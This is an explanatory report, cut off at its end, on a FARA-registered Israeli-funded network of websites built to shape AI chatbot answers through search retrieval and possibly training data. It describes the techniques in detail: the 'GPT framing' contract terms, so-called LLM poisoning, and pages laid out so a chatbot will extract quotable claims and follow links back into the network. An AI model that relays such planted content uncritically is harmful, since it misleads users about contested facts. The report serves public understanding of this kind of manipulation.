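# Clock Tower X's pro-Israel websites written for AI chatbots

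## Who built the websites, and how a chatbot comes to read a page

The Clock Tower network is a group of about ten websites that Clock Tower X, a digital influence firm in Ohio, publishes on behalf of the State of Israel. Their articles defend Israel's conduct in Gaza and argue for its alliance with the United States and, since early 2026, for the war against Iran. Few people read the articles. Clock Tower X wrote them mainly for search engines and AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often search the web before they answer.

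On July 28, 2026, the American outlet Drop Site News published an investigation of the network by the reporter Nick Cleveland-Stout. Its opening, which also appears in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, describes hundreds of blog posts since October 2025 on sites that mostly draw a few hundred unique visitors a month. A Portuguese version, Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), counts ten sites. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) counts nine, and the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counts at least eleven.

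The headline of the Drop Site article ends with "It's Working," which could mean several things. A chatbot's search may find one of the pages. The chatbot may cite the page by showing a link to it with the answer. The page may change what the chatbot answers. Or a new model may have been trained on the page's text. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and press coverage often doesn't distinguish between them.

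### The firm, its client and the companies in between

Brad Parscale, who owns Clock Tower X, was digital director of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and managed the 2020 campaign. He is also chief strategy officer of Salem Media Group, a conservative Christian broadcaster. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) lists Clock Tower X among three American firms that were formed in the summer of 2025 and took on publicity work for Israel that year.

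Clock Tower X's client is the State of Israel, acting through its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's chief of staff, Eran Shayovich, is the company's point of contact, according to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine. Shayovich's LinkedIn profile describes a campaign called "project 545", which is meant to strengthen Israel's communication with foreign publics.

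The ministry pays Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, through intermediaries. The Israeli Government Advertising Agency, known as Lapam, engaged the French advertising group Havas, whose German branch in Frankfurt subcontracted Clock Tower X. Some reports describe Israel as having hired Parscale directly at first, but Porath (2026), in *Israel's flailing chatbot army*, cites a September 2025 filing that already shows Havas as an intermediary. Havas has used other American subcontractors for the same client, including SKDKnickerbocker, a public relations firm close to the Democratic Party. SKDKnickerbocker had a contract to spread pro-Israel messages on social media with a bot farm, but withdrew just as Clock Tower X was starting.

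The technical partner is Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm has invested. It sells software that models how search engines rank pages. Clock Tower X's first contract with Havas listed the software as a tool for making the client's messages more visible.

Parscale is open about the purpose of the sites. He told the Washington Examiner that "ensuring that accurate information is represented in search and AI systems" was ethical, and that his filings with the US government disclosed everything. He rejected the description "foreign influence campaign", saying that the sites correct false claims by Iran and agree with American policy.

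### What the law makes public

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, requires those filings. It allows people to do publicity for a foreign government, but they must disclose the work in files that anyone can read. An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work, and before starting it. The agent must also file every written agreement with the client, including later changes, and describe the terms of any oral agreement.

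The law covers much more than lobbying. The notes on the standard form, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June with its latest agreement, define political activity to include attempts to influence "any section of the public within the United States" on domestic or foreign policy, and this can include blog posts. On the same form, the firm describes its job as supporting a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, which gives little idea of the range of subjects on the sites.

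An agent must also label what it publishes, known as informational materials, and file copies. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of the firm's filings has a new batch roughly every second day through July 2026. The material that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on August 3 says it is "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel" and then refers readers to the Justice Department. Each website carries this FARA label at the bottom of the page.

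FARA requires the agent to label the pages, but it does not require a search engine or chatbot that repeats a claim from them to include the label.

### From the first contract to late 2026

- August 27, 2025: Clock Tower X drafted its contract, according to Responsible Statecraft. It registered under FARA on September 18, which is probably why some reports date the hiring to August and others to September.
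- September 29, 2025: the first press reports appeared. The New Arab's *Israel hires new firm to create content, train ChatGPT* (2025) followed a day later.
- October 2025: the blog posts began.
- December 26, 2025: the firm filed papers that enlarged the programme by half, as Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, reported. Its filings by then named at least nine brands.
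- Late February 2026: the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within days the network was publishing articles in favour of the war, which Shaw (2026), in *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, described in April.
- April 25, 2026: Axios reported that Israel had renewed the contract, and explained Market Brew's part in the work.
- May 28, 2026: Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026), in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*, traced payments from Clock Tower X to companies that Parscale's political allies run.
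- June 2, 2026: Havas and Clock Tower X made a new agreement, with monthly payments scheduled through October.
- July 14, 2026: Time magazine reported that Parscale had also built a network of paid influencers. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), summarizing the investigation, quoted a complaint from Jerusalem: "He was supposed to make things better. Things have only gotten worse."
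- July 28, 2026: Drop Site published its investigation.

Since then most of the news has been about other contractors. In August Politico reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website in the style of a think tank that published at least 100 articles in little more than a week. Piro, a New York media company and another Havas subcontractor, made the site, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). The Hanover site is not part of the Clock Tower network, though the two share a client, an intermediary and apparently a method. On September 22, Thakker's *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (2026) reported on another website of this kind.

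The most recent addition is Starboard, a Virginia marketing firm that registered on October 28 to run a 120-day "persuasion pilot" for Israel. According to *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026), its contract is with LDRS Group, a Tel Aviv influencer agency, and the work includes polling to measure how many people it persuades and at what cost. The pilot looks like a return to persuading people directly, since Starboard's main asset is a database of conservative Americans.

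### How a page reaches an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A web page can affect the chatbot's answers if the chatbot finds the page in a search while answering a question, or if the page was part of the text the model learned from.

The search route is called web retrieval. Suppose someone asks whether the United States gains from military cooperation with Israel. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, perhaps "benefits of US-Israel military cooperation", and sends them to an index, which is a searchable catalogue of web pages. A crawler, a program that follows links across the web, has already copied these pages. The index returns a ranked list, and the system gives the model the question and passages from some of the results. The model writes an answer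 from this text, and the system attaches links to the pages it used.

The companies describe this in similar terms in their own documentation, which NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) summarizes. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search function can rewrite a question as several queries, send them to search providers, look at the results and search again before answering. Google's Gemini generates queries and runs them through Google Search. Microsoft's Copilot sends its queries to Bing. Perplexity, an AI search company, says it searches the internet in real time and summarizes what it finds. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's web results can vary from one moment to the next because they depend on third-party infrastructure. It also said that it reviews cases where low-quality sources reach users.

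So chatbots often find pages through an ordinary search engine. Copilot is unlikely to use a page that Bing has not indexed, but a page that ranks high in Bing for the right query has a good chance, even if few people visit it. The system may still not select the page from the search results, or the model may not use the passage taken from it. Even a link in the finished answer doesn't prove that the page influenced it, because the model might have written the same sentence from the other results, or from none.

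These systems also work with passages from a page, and the FARA label is at the bottom. If a system takes two paragraphs from the middle of an article, the model may never receive the label.

The training route is slower and much harder to observe. Long before a model's release, its developer gathers text from the web and other sources, filters it, and trains the model to predict it piece by piece. Each prediction leads to tiny adjustments in the model's internal numbers, which together make it more likely to produce some statements than others. The model contains no record of which page contributed what, so an answer drawn from training normally has no source to link to. Readers therefore can't click through to a Clock Tower page and find the label, as they can when a claim from the network appears in a search-based answer.

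Retrieval also works faster than training. A chatbot can find a page soon after a search engine indexes it, which suits articles about a war that began the same week. A model whose training text was collected before October 2025 cannot have learned anything from the network, but it can read the network's pages today if it has a search tool.

OpenAI uses one crawler, OAI-SearchBot, to collect pages that may appear in ChatGPT's search results, and another, GPTBot, to collect pages that may help train future models. A website's owner can allow one and block the other. A link to a page in ChatGPT therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has trained a model on that page. Blocking GPTBot also doesn't guarantee that a page stays out of training, since developers also use archives that others have collected. The best known is Common Crawl, a non-profit public archive of web pages, where Drop Site found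 copies of the network's pages from early 2026.

Much of the coverage describes the effort as "training" chatbots, and Drop Site calls the whole effort "LLM poisoning". Strictly, that term refers only to planting text for a language model to learn from in training. The contract promises websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which would cover either training or retrieval. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, described only retrieval when he spoke to Axios. He called it a "misconception" that anyone can persuade AI systems directly, and said the work is to make information more likely to come up when someone asks.

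### Writing for the machine

Stouffer was describing generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and arranging pages so that chatbots are more likely to find and cite them. It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the older business of getting a page near the top of search results. SEO practitioners choose words that match common queries, link related pages to one another and organize a site so that crawlers can read it easily. Search engines keep their ranking formulas largely secret, which creates a market for software like Market Brew's, designed to imitate them.

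SEO aims to get people to click through to a page, where its writer can try to persuade them. Porath points out that people who ask a chatbot get the answer itself, in conversational language, and may never read anything else. The page therefore has to include a passage that a program will select and reuse. Most SEO skills still apply, because the page must first come up in a search, but GEO also involves making statements easy to extract from the page.

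The Hanover Institute's pages are a clear example. According to NoonPost, their titles are questions a user might type, followed by a summary of findings, short subheadings, figures, tables and a list of references. A title that repeats the user's question helps the page match the query, and a "key findings" box contains a few sentences that a chatbot can easily quote. Piro openly advertises such work as content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

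According to Axios, Parscale's team built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the team's Clock Tower sites. The team concluded that AI platforms are most likely to use material that is well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organized. This is plausible, but the test's reliability depends on how closely the imitation matches real chatbots. The team has said that real chatbots now use information from the sites, but it has declined to publish the data.

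## What the contract and the US filings show

Clock Tower X's Justice Department file (registration number 7649) is the best evidence of what Israel wanted from the firm and what it agreed to pay. The firm signed its first contract with Havas Media Germany on September 8, 2025, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), an article that the small outlet disclosed drafting with Claude. Parscale registered on September 18, the last of the ten days the law allows. According to Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel*, he stated on a registration form that the State of Israel supervised Havas.

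### What Clock Tower X agreed to do

The first contract provided $6 million, at $1.5 million a month through December 31, 2025. Sludge reported that Clock Tower X also agreed to add matching funds of its own, which is unusual for a contractor.

Most of the reported terms concern social media. Every month the firm had to make at least 100 "root creative assets", such as videos, graphics, audio clips and written pieces, plus 5,000 variants of them. At least 80 percent of the content had to suit Gen Z (people born from about 1997 to 2012) on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Responsible Statecraft connected this with a July 2025 Gallup poll in which 9 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported Israel's military action in Gaza.

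The firm also had to deliver 50 million paid impressions (appearances of an advertisement on someone's screen) a month. The contract set an average price of under $2 per thousand, so the monthly minimum would cost less than $100,000, or under 7 percent of what Havas was paying. Either the firm planned to buy far more advertising than the minimum, or most of the money was for other things.

The contract required Clock Tower X to give Israel a report on American culture, demographics and sentiment within 30 days, and updated analyses every month after that. The firm also agreed to work Israel's messages into the programmes and websites of Salem Media, where Parscale is an executive.

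Clock Tower X promised the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations." It also agreed to run monthly search engine optimization campaigns and to use Market Brew's software to "improve the visibility and ranking of relevant narratives."

### What "GPT framing" could mean

"GPT framing" isn't a standard term in marketing or computer science. GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, but people often use it for any chatbot. In media studies, framing means choosing which parts of a subject to emphasize. An answer about journalists killed in Gaza, for instance, could open with the number of deaths or with claims that many of the dead had links to armed groups. A "framing result" is presumably an answer with the emphasis Israel's government would choose.

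The phrase doesn't specify how the websites would produce such answers. Responsible Statecraft, which first reported the contract, explained the phrase by noting that models learn from text across the internet. Arab News' *How PR firms are whitewashing genocide in Gaza to rebrand Israel's global* went further, describing the aim as putting pro-Israel narratives "directly into the training data".

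The wording seems more likely to refer to web retrieval than to training. The contract ran for four months, and the first blog posts appeared in October. For Israel to see any result from training within the contract's term, a developer would have had to collect those pages, train a model on them and release it before the end of December. A search engine can index a new page within days. The tools in the contract are also meant to raise a page's search ranking, which has much more to do with retrieval than with whether a developer trains on the page. But the wording does not exclude training, and whoever wrote it may not have had a particular mechanism in mind.

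The contract sets a numerical target and a price for advertising, but press accounts mention no comparable target for chatbots, such as a number of citations or a list of test questions. According to the Washington Examiner, the general measure of performance is "sentiment movement" among the people the content reaches. It would be hard to prove from these terms whether Clock Tower X had delivered its "GPT framing results".

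The phrase is strong evidence of intent, though. Clock Tower X signed a contract containing it and then had to make the contract public, and Parscale has since confirmed the aim.

### How the payments add up to $46.5 million

Drop Site News and others describe a $46.5 million contract. The figure appears to be the sum of three agreements.

| Agreement | Months covered | Amount | Make-up | Source |
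|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | to December 2025 | $6 million | four payments of $1.5 million | Sludge |
| December 2025 | probably January to March 2026 | $9 million | $6 million, plus a $3 million advertising budget | Washington Examiner |
| June 2026 | April to October 2026 | $31.5 million | seven payments of $4.5 million | Clock Tower X |

Press accounts differ on whether the $9 million in the December filing includes the original $6 million. Poulson and Responsible Statecraft described the filing as an increase in the contract's value from $6 million to $9 million. If so, Israel had committed only $9 million by March 2026, and the total through October would be $40.5 million. Axios reported in late April that Israel had paid the firm $9 million, which is consistent with that account. The Washington Examiner, however, described the $9 million as the terms of the "most recent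 contract", which would make it an addition to the original $6 million.

A later filing makes it very likely that the $6 million and $9 million were separate sums, totaling $15 million. Registered agents must report every six months what they have received and spent, in a supplemental statement. Clock Tower X filed its first on May 18, 2026, and Cleveland-Stout and Sweet reported in The Intercept that the firm had received more than $15 million from Havas. An agent's first statement normally covers the six months after registration, which in this case ended in March, before the payments of $4.5 million began. If the $9 million were a running total, the firm would have received only $13.5 million even with April's payment included.

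So the December agreement was probably a new contract, larger than the first, and $46.5 million is the better estimate of the total. If so, Israel's monthly commitment rose from $1.5 million in autumn 2025 to around $3 million in the winter and $4.5 million from April. Israel raised its whole public diplomacy budget from $150 million in 2025 to $730 million in 2026, according to The Intercept.

The last $31.5 million appears in a schedule of payments, which doesn't prove that Havas paid it. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* (2026) pointed out on November 2 that the schedule does not establish how much anyone spent.

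### What the money paid for

The websites were only one part of the work, and probably a small part of the cost, but some coverage treats the full amount as their price. Democracy Now! (2026), an American news programme, reported that Israel had awarded Parscale's firm $46.5 million for a project that "involves creating websites and blog posts".

By the May statement, Clock Tower X had received about $15 million and passed on $13 million of it to other companies. The largest payment, $6 million, went to SparkFire Technologies, which runs a text-message campaign. Portman Road Strategies, run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. A Salem subsidiary received over $500,000 for advertisements, and Three Tech, a software developer, received nearly $500,000.

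The Intercept does not give a separate figure for the websites. Spending on texts, Portman Road and Salem totaled about $11.5 million, leaving roughly $3.5 million for everything else, including software, other contractors and whatever Clock Tower X kept. The websites therefore cost at most a few million dollars up to that point, and possibly much less, unless some of Portman Road's consulting fee paid for work on them.

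The June agreement gives even less detail. Its schedule labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising" and has no line for websites, texts or chatbots. Elsewhere on the form, Clock Tower X called the arrangement a "monthly fee for services". The firm kept publishing articles during these months, so either "Digital Advertising" covers more than advertising or the money for the sites came from somewhere else.

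The text messages began in November 2025. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* documented dozens of conversations in which "John", "Sara" or "Tom", from "Friends for Peace" or "Partners in Peace", asked Americans for their views on Israel and then tried to change them. When a mother in Alabama wrote that she got much of her news from X, "John" warned her about fake accounts from Gaza and sent a video from Allies for Peace, a YouTube channel that Clock Tower X runs. "Tom" sent a man named Nate to Allyvia, a website in the Clock Tower network, after Nate demanded sources. The sites are therefore meant partly for human readers, because the people behind the texts need pages to link to.

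SparkFire's software uses AI to write personal messages and analyses the replies to target later messages. The company claims a 45 percent "conversion rate". By August 2026 the campaign had sent texts to millions of Americans, according to WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), an interview with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

On May 29, Clock Tower X (2026) also filed copies of emails from "The Truth about Iran", which it had sent from an Allyvia address. A message that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on June 28 includes a request for supporters to share "these exact points" with three people. One of the points is that Israel's deterrence helps the United States avoid wider wars.

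It is unclear whether the work continued after October 2026, when the schedule ends. EconoTimes described the same schedule on November 2 and mentioned no extension. This is weak evidence that the work ended, because a new agreement could start before it becomes public. Clock Tower X dated its last agreement June 2 and filed it on June 7, more than two months after the start of the first period it covers. The firm was still growing in the summer. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of filings includes forms from eight people who joined the project's registration between May 18 and July 31.

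### The stated purpose and the work

In 2025 Clock Tower X described its assignment as helping to "execute a nationwide campaign in the United States to combat antisemitism". In June 2026, after months of publishing about a war, it used nearly the same words.

The war articles Shaw described presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights and linked anti-war protesters to funding networks close to the Chinese Communist Party. On June 2, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a page from Cognitura, a site that supposedly explains how radical groups recruit members. The page is about data centers and includes a passage on China's investment in AI and energy.

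Some of the network's work is plausibly connected with fighting antisemitism. False stories about Israel can feed hostility towards Jews, and a campaign against that hostility might reasonably try to correct them. The network's material on data centers and the case for bombing Iran is much harder to connect with this purpose. The original contract's practical terms are a better guide to the work, since they concern young Americans' opinions about Israel and the answers that chatbots give.

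### Is registered work open work?

Parscale argues that Clock Tower X hid nothing. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, saying the firm had listed its brands and activities in public filings. He has a good case on the websites, since each one carries the FARA label and the filings name the brands. In a critical article, the Washington Examiner conceded that the operation was more transparent than many foreign influence efforts, whose organizers often don't register.

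Craig Holman, who works on lobbying and government ethics at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the same newspaper that Israel's wider campaign, which includes paid influencers and direct contact with Congress, was "anything but normal lobbying activity". He said he had never heard of any lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results. Holman's objection is mostly to the method, so Parscale's registration doesn't answer it. By registering, Parscale accepted that FARA applies to his work, though he denies that it is a "foreign influence campaign". The law doesn't exempt an agent whose message is true or agrees with US policy.

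The text messages are the weakest point in his defence. Responsible Statecraft could find no organization matching "Friends for Peace" or "Partners in Peace", and most of the people the campaign contacted didn't know who was writing. Some thought it was the National Collegiate Honors Council, an education group with an unrelated programme called Partners in Peace. In one conversation, though, the sender acknowledged the support of Clock Tower X "on behalf of the State of Israel". A FARA lawyer said each text should include a conspicuous statement of that kind if Clock Tower X was behind them. The lawyer expected that the Justice Department would most likely send a letter asking the firm to comply, if it acted at all.

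In July 2026, Vice President JD Vance, who had been leading peace talks with Iran, complained on a podcast of a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign undermining*. He was referring to Time's report on Parscale's paid influencers. Parscale had told Time it was "completely false" that he was coordinating an effort to prolong the war, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

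Both sides are partly right, because they describe different audiences. A reporter who searches the Justice Department's database can learn who pays Clock Tower X, roughly how much, and what it publishes. A person who receives a text from "John" learns none of this unless told, and a chatbot's user may not either. The filings have also become less useful as the sums have grown. The first $6 million came with monthly quotas and a promise about chatbots, but more than two thirds of the total is described only as "Digital Advertising".

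### What the filings cannot show

In its contract, Clock Tower X promised 50 million paid impressions a month, but the filings described in the press don't show whether it delivered them. When Poulson looked at its YouTube channel in early 2026, the most popular video had about 8,900 views, though the firm could have bought the impressions elsewhere.

Drop Site connected two people on the project with the Senate campaign of Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican. Their individual forms show that they worked for Clock Tower X. As EconoTimes noted, the forms do not show that Israel paid for or directed anything in the Rogers campaign.

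The most useful documents for judging the websites' effect on chatbots would be those Clock Tower X prepares for its client. The contract requires regular analyses of public sentiment, and Parscale's team has tested whether AI systems use the sites. FARA requires agents to file the material they distribute to the public, but they can keep their progress reports to a client private. Israel may therefore know much more than the public does about whether the websites have changed chatbots' answers.

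## What the websites publish

The informational materials that Clock Tower X files with the Justice Department include many of the network's articles, with their menus, links and FARA labels, so anyone can read what a chatbot would find on the sites.

### Eleven sites, each with its own identity

The fullest list, which the Washington Examiner published in March 2026, has eleven sites. At first glance, they look like independent organizations. The table combines that list with slogans that Poulson collected and wording from pages the firm filed.

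| Site | How it presents itself | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Allyvia | "Policy and Updates on the US and Israel Alliance" | What Americans gain from the alliance, especially in defence |
| Paxpoint | "Showcasing Israel's Pursuit of Peace & Coexistence" | Israel's agreements with Arab states, conditions for peace in Gaza |
| Fact Signal | A fact-checking site "Exposing Propaganda and Misinformation" | Replies to criticism of Israel, Hamas, Iran |
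| Cognitura | A "Research & Education Platform" | How radical groups recruit, Hamas |
| Justorium | "Justice and Law in Defense of Freedom" | International law, the Gaza blockade, alleged bias on Wikipedia |
| Culturavia | "Celebrating Cultural Ties Between US & Israel" | Christianity and Judaism, shared values, sport |
| Compassion Pulse | A humanitarian site | Aid to Gaza, the human cost of war |
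| Econora | "Building Prosperity Through US and Israel Economic Partnership" | Trade and investment |
| Innovascope | A site about Israeli innovation | Technology, start-ups, medicine |
| Feeding You Fiction | A fact-checking campaign with a skull in its logo | Videos attacking press coverage of Gaza |
| Truth About Iran | A source of information about Iran | Criticism of Iran's government |

Axios counted nine sites in April and Drop Site counted ten in July, probably because they were counting different things. Axios was describing the sites that Parscale's team designed to match how AI platforms "think", and nine of the eleven fit that description. Those nine all have .org addresses, and most publish long, structured articles.

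Feeding You Fiction and Truth About Iran have .com addresses and look more like ordinary political campaigns. The home page of Clock Tower X's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025) is mostly short videos and a form asking for visitors' email addresses and phone numbers. Truth About Iran sends mass emails. Excluding these two, the total is nine.

It isn't certain which ten sites Drop Site counted. The simplest guess is the nine .org sites and one of the other two. The Portuguese version in Correio do Brasil describes Allyvia, Fact Signal and Paxpoint individually.

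Poulson also counted nine in early 2026, but he was counting brands, so his list includes Allies for Peace, which is a video channel. It leaves out Cognitura and Compassion Pulse, although the material Clock Tower X (2025) filed on December 29 includes a Compassion Pulse article.

### What the articles argue

Paxpoint presents Israel as a country that seeks peace. One of its main subjects is the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that established normal relations between Israel and several Arab states. In December 2025 it presented a gas deal with Egypt as good for peace and security in the region.

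On Gaza, Paxpoint's articles are mostly about the terms on which Israel should accept peace. *Disarming Hamas Is the Only Path to Lasting Peace* (Clock Tower X, 2026) argues that political and economic progress must wait until Hamas returns the body of Ran Gvili, the last Israeli hostage, and that earlier rounds of fighting ended in partial deals that left Hamas armed and so led to the next war. An article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on July 8 applies the same reasoning to rebuilding. The writer argues that a new civilian committee could govern Gaza only if it had a monopoly on force, so money that arrives while Hamas is still armed could end up under Hamas's control. This is a serious policy argument and also the Israeli government's position.

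Allyvia, Econora, Innovascope and Culturavia are about what Americans gain from the US alliance with Israel. One typical article, on Allyvia, is about Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East. Israel moved into Central Command's area after decades under European Command. The article credits the move with making joint exercises routine and helping American, European and Arab forces stop Iranian missiles and drones in 2024 and 2025.

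The social media posts that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in August put the question more bluntly: "If America sends billions to Israel, what does America actually get back?" Their answer is that Israel is fighting organizations that also threaten Americans. This argument seems aimed at people tired of paying for foreign wars, including many of Trump's voters.

Culturavia appeals to religion and shared values. Its subjects include an Assyrian inscription that supposedly confirms the Bible and an Israeli basketball player's season in Portland. Some articles are much more hostile, such as "Why Palestinianism Conflicts With Christian Moral Teaching", published in December 2025.

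The network deals with settlements and Palestinian statehood less directly. An Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in January covers a campaign to make American governments call the West Bank "Judea and Samaria", the biblical name Israel's government uses. Representative Claudia Tenney and Senator Tom Cotton have introduced bills that would require the term in federal documents. Allyvia presents the change as the return of a historic name, but the name implies an Israeli claim to the land. Most governments regard the West Bank as occupied territory whose future Israel and the Palestinians must negotiate.

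Much of the material on the Gaza war blames Hamas for the suffering there. Compassion Pulse's December article describes Israeli forces protecting aid trucks from looters and opening evacuation routes for families. Clock Tower X's *The Underground Terror State* (2026), published on Cognitura, argues that Hamas's tunnels change how people should understand the whole conflict, and relies on the Israeli military's estimate that soldiers recently uncovered and destroyed about 16 kilometres of them.

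Several sites also reject the charge that Israel has committed genocide. Fact Signal does so directly. According to the title of a Compassion Pulse page, Hamas has debunked "its own genocide claim" by releasing new casualty figures. Cognitura has a page on whether the harm to civilians is genocide or self-defence.

The network also attacks sources of information about the war. Feeding You Fiction says on its home page that "the press isn't telling the truth about Gaza" and that too many outlets amplify Hamas's lies. On January 2, 2026, Justorium argued that Wikipedia's articles on Israel and Gaza show signs of "coordinated bias and manipulation". This could matter because chatbots often rely on Wikipedia. In social media posts that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on July 28, Cognitura warned that Hamas had moved from deadly attacks to "persuading narratives from within our own institutions".

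A milder article, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February, uses the working definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, to distinguish antisemitism from criticism of Israel's government. The writer stresses that this definition protects political criticism. Critics of the definition disagree, because several of its examples of antisemitism concern statements about Israel. Of the articles described here, this is one of the closest to the firm's stated job of fighting antisemitism.

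### How the output changed with the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on February 28, 2026, according to AAP FactCheck's *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*. Filings from earlier in February cover energy, military cooperation, democratic values and antisemitism. The network began covering the war within days, and the Washington Examiner found hundreds of pages of its articles in filings from the following weeks.

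Articles that Shaw examined claim that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes and were "already seeing in these strikes the possibility of liberation". They present the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable end of a conflict that Iran started in 1979. The Washington Examiner identified other common themes:

- Iran has a long history of training terrorists and abusing human rights.
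- Iran provoked the war, and the war was necessary.
- The war hurts Russia and China.
- American intervention could lead to democracy in Iran.

Some of this is well documented, including Iran's support for armed groups and its repression of protesters. Other claims are selective, and the claim that war could bring democracy is a prediction. Some Iranians probably did welcome the strikes, but that is little evidence of what a country of about 90 million people thought. Another Fact Signal article discusses the government's shutdown of the internet, which makes opinion in Iran hard to measure. A history that begins in 1979 also leaves out the 1953 coup, in which the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister.

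The new subject spread beyond the security sites. Justorium, the legal site, covered Iran in material that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on March 20. A Fact Signal article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on March 26 describes Iran's threats and drone attacks against Gulf states. Culturavia, which usually covers faith and heritage, covered the fighting on Israel's northern border. *Hezbollah’s Abuse of Christian Sites* (Clock Tower X, 2026) accuses Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, of hiding military equipment beneath churches. The article fits the site's Christian theme and could prepare readers for news that Israel had bombed a church.

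Truth About Iran was a new site when the Washington Examiner described it in March. In one of the site's emails, sent on April 22, Clock Tower X told supporters that "if you mess with America, there are consequences", which is much closer to a campaign speech than to the measured style of the articles. In June the network was still praising joint American and Israeli operations in a Fact Signal article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed. By late July Gaza was again a major subject.

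The change suggests that the network's content follows the Israeli government's needs at the time. Someone running a reference site on Gaza or antisemitism would have had less reason to start covering Iran within days.

### A nuclear plant in Israel

On February 4, 2026, Allyvia published Clock Tower X's *A Strategic Power Move*. The article mainly claims that the United States is "moving forward with construction" of a nuclear power plant in Israel to supply data centers.

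The article is short, and its table of contents lists seven parts, from "Key takeaways" to "Conclusion". The takeaways are five complete sentences. Each makes sense without the rest of the page, so a chatbot could copy any of them into an answer. According to one, the project complies with American law on nuclear exports because Israel receives no technology.

According to Allyvia, American law generally prevents the transfer of nuclear technology to Israel because Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposed solution is for the United States to own and run the reactor itself, on land under American jurisdiction, much like a military base.

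The article gives no source for the project and names no agency, company, site, budget or completion date. Its closest thing to evidence is a December meeting at which Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, supposedly discussed nuclear energy, but a discussion between two leaders is weak evidence of construction. Readers would need another source before believing the main claim, and Allyvia doesn't provide one.

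The article also leaves out the obvious objections. It doesn't mention the risk of putting a reactor in a country that Iran has repeatedly attacked with missiles, or Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons, which are widely believed to be the reason Israel stays outside the treaty.

### Permanent control of Gaza

Fact Signal's "Is Israel Aiming for Permanent Control Over Gaza?", which Clock Tower X (2026) filed on July 24, is much longer and more cautious. Its title is a question someone might type into a chatbot. Fact Signal describes itself in its header as a "Global Intelligence Hub" and lists the article under "Disinformation Analysis", although the article doesn't identify any disinformation.

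The article begins with Gaza's history. Israel captured Gaza from Egypt in 1967, built settlements there, and withdrew its soldiers and about 8,000 settlers in 2005. Hamas seized control in 2007, and Israel tightened its restrictions on movement and trade. The article then presents arguments for and against permanent Israeli control, compares Gaza with southern Lebanon and Sinai, and concludes that military presence alone doesn't settle the question.

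Most of these facts are correct. The article also acknowledges that Israeli measures have "major humanitarian consequences for civilians" and that some Israeli officials want to expand settlements or oppose a fully sovereign Palestinian state. But it doesn't name or quote these officials, so readers can't judge how much power they have. Its only reference to the legality of settlements is a mention of "disputes over the Fourth Geneva Convention". In July 2024 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion that the settlements violate international law and that Israel's presence in the occupied territories is unlawful. Israel rejects that opinion.

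The sources are the weakest part. The article has dozens of links, as a well-researched article might, but almost all of them lead to Fact Signal or to its sister sites. Many have little to do with the words they are attached to:

- "Oslo Accords", the name of the Israeli-Palestinian agreements of the 1990s, leads to a page of terms for mobile phone users.
- "Six-Day War" leads to a list of Fact Signal's own posts.
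- "Sinai Peninsula" leads to an article about Iranian leaders and bloodshed in the Middle East.
- The words about Israel removing its settlements lead to an article on Iran's military tactics.

It looks as though software inserted the links, or nobody checked them. They would be more useful to a crawler moving around the network than to a reader checking a fact.

The subheadings have a similar problem. They make the page look like a summary of research, but readers can't tell whose research it is. One paragraph begins with "Academic Research", but its only link leads to another list of Fact Signal's posts. Others begin with "Documentation" or "Expert Commentary" without identifying a document or an expert.

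### A food blockade

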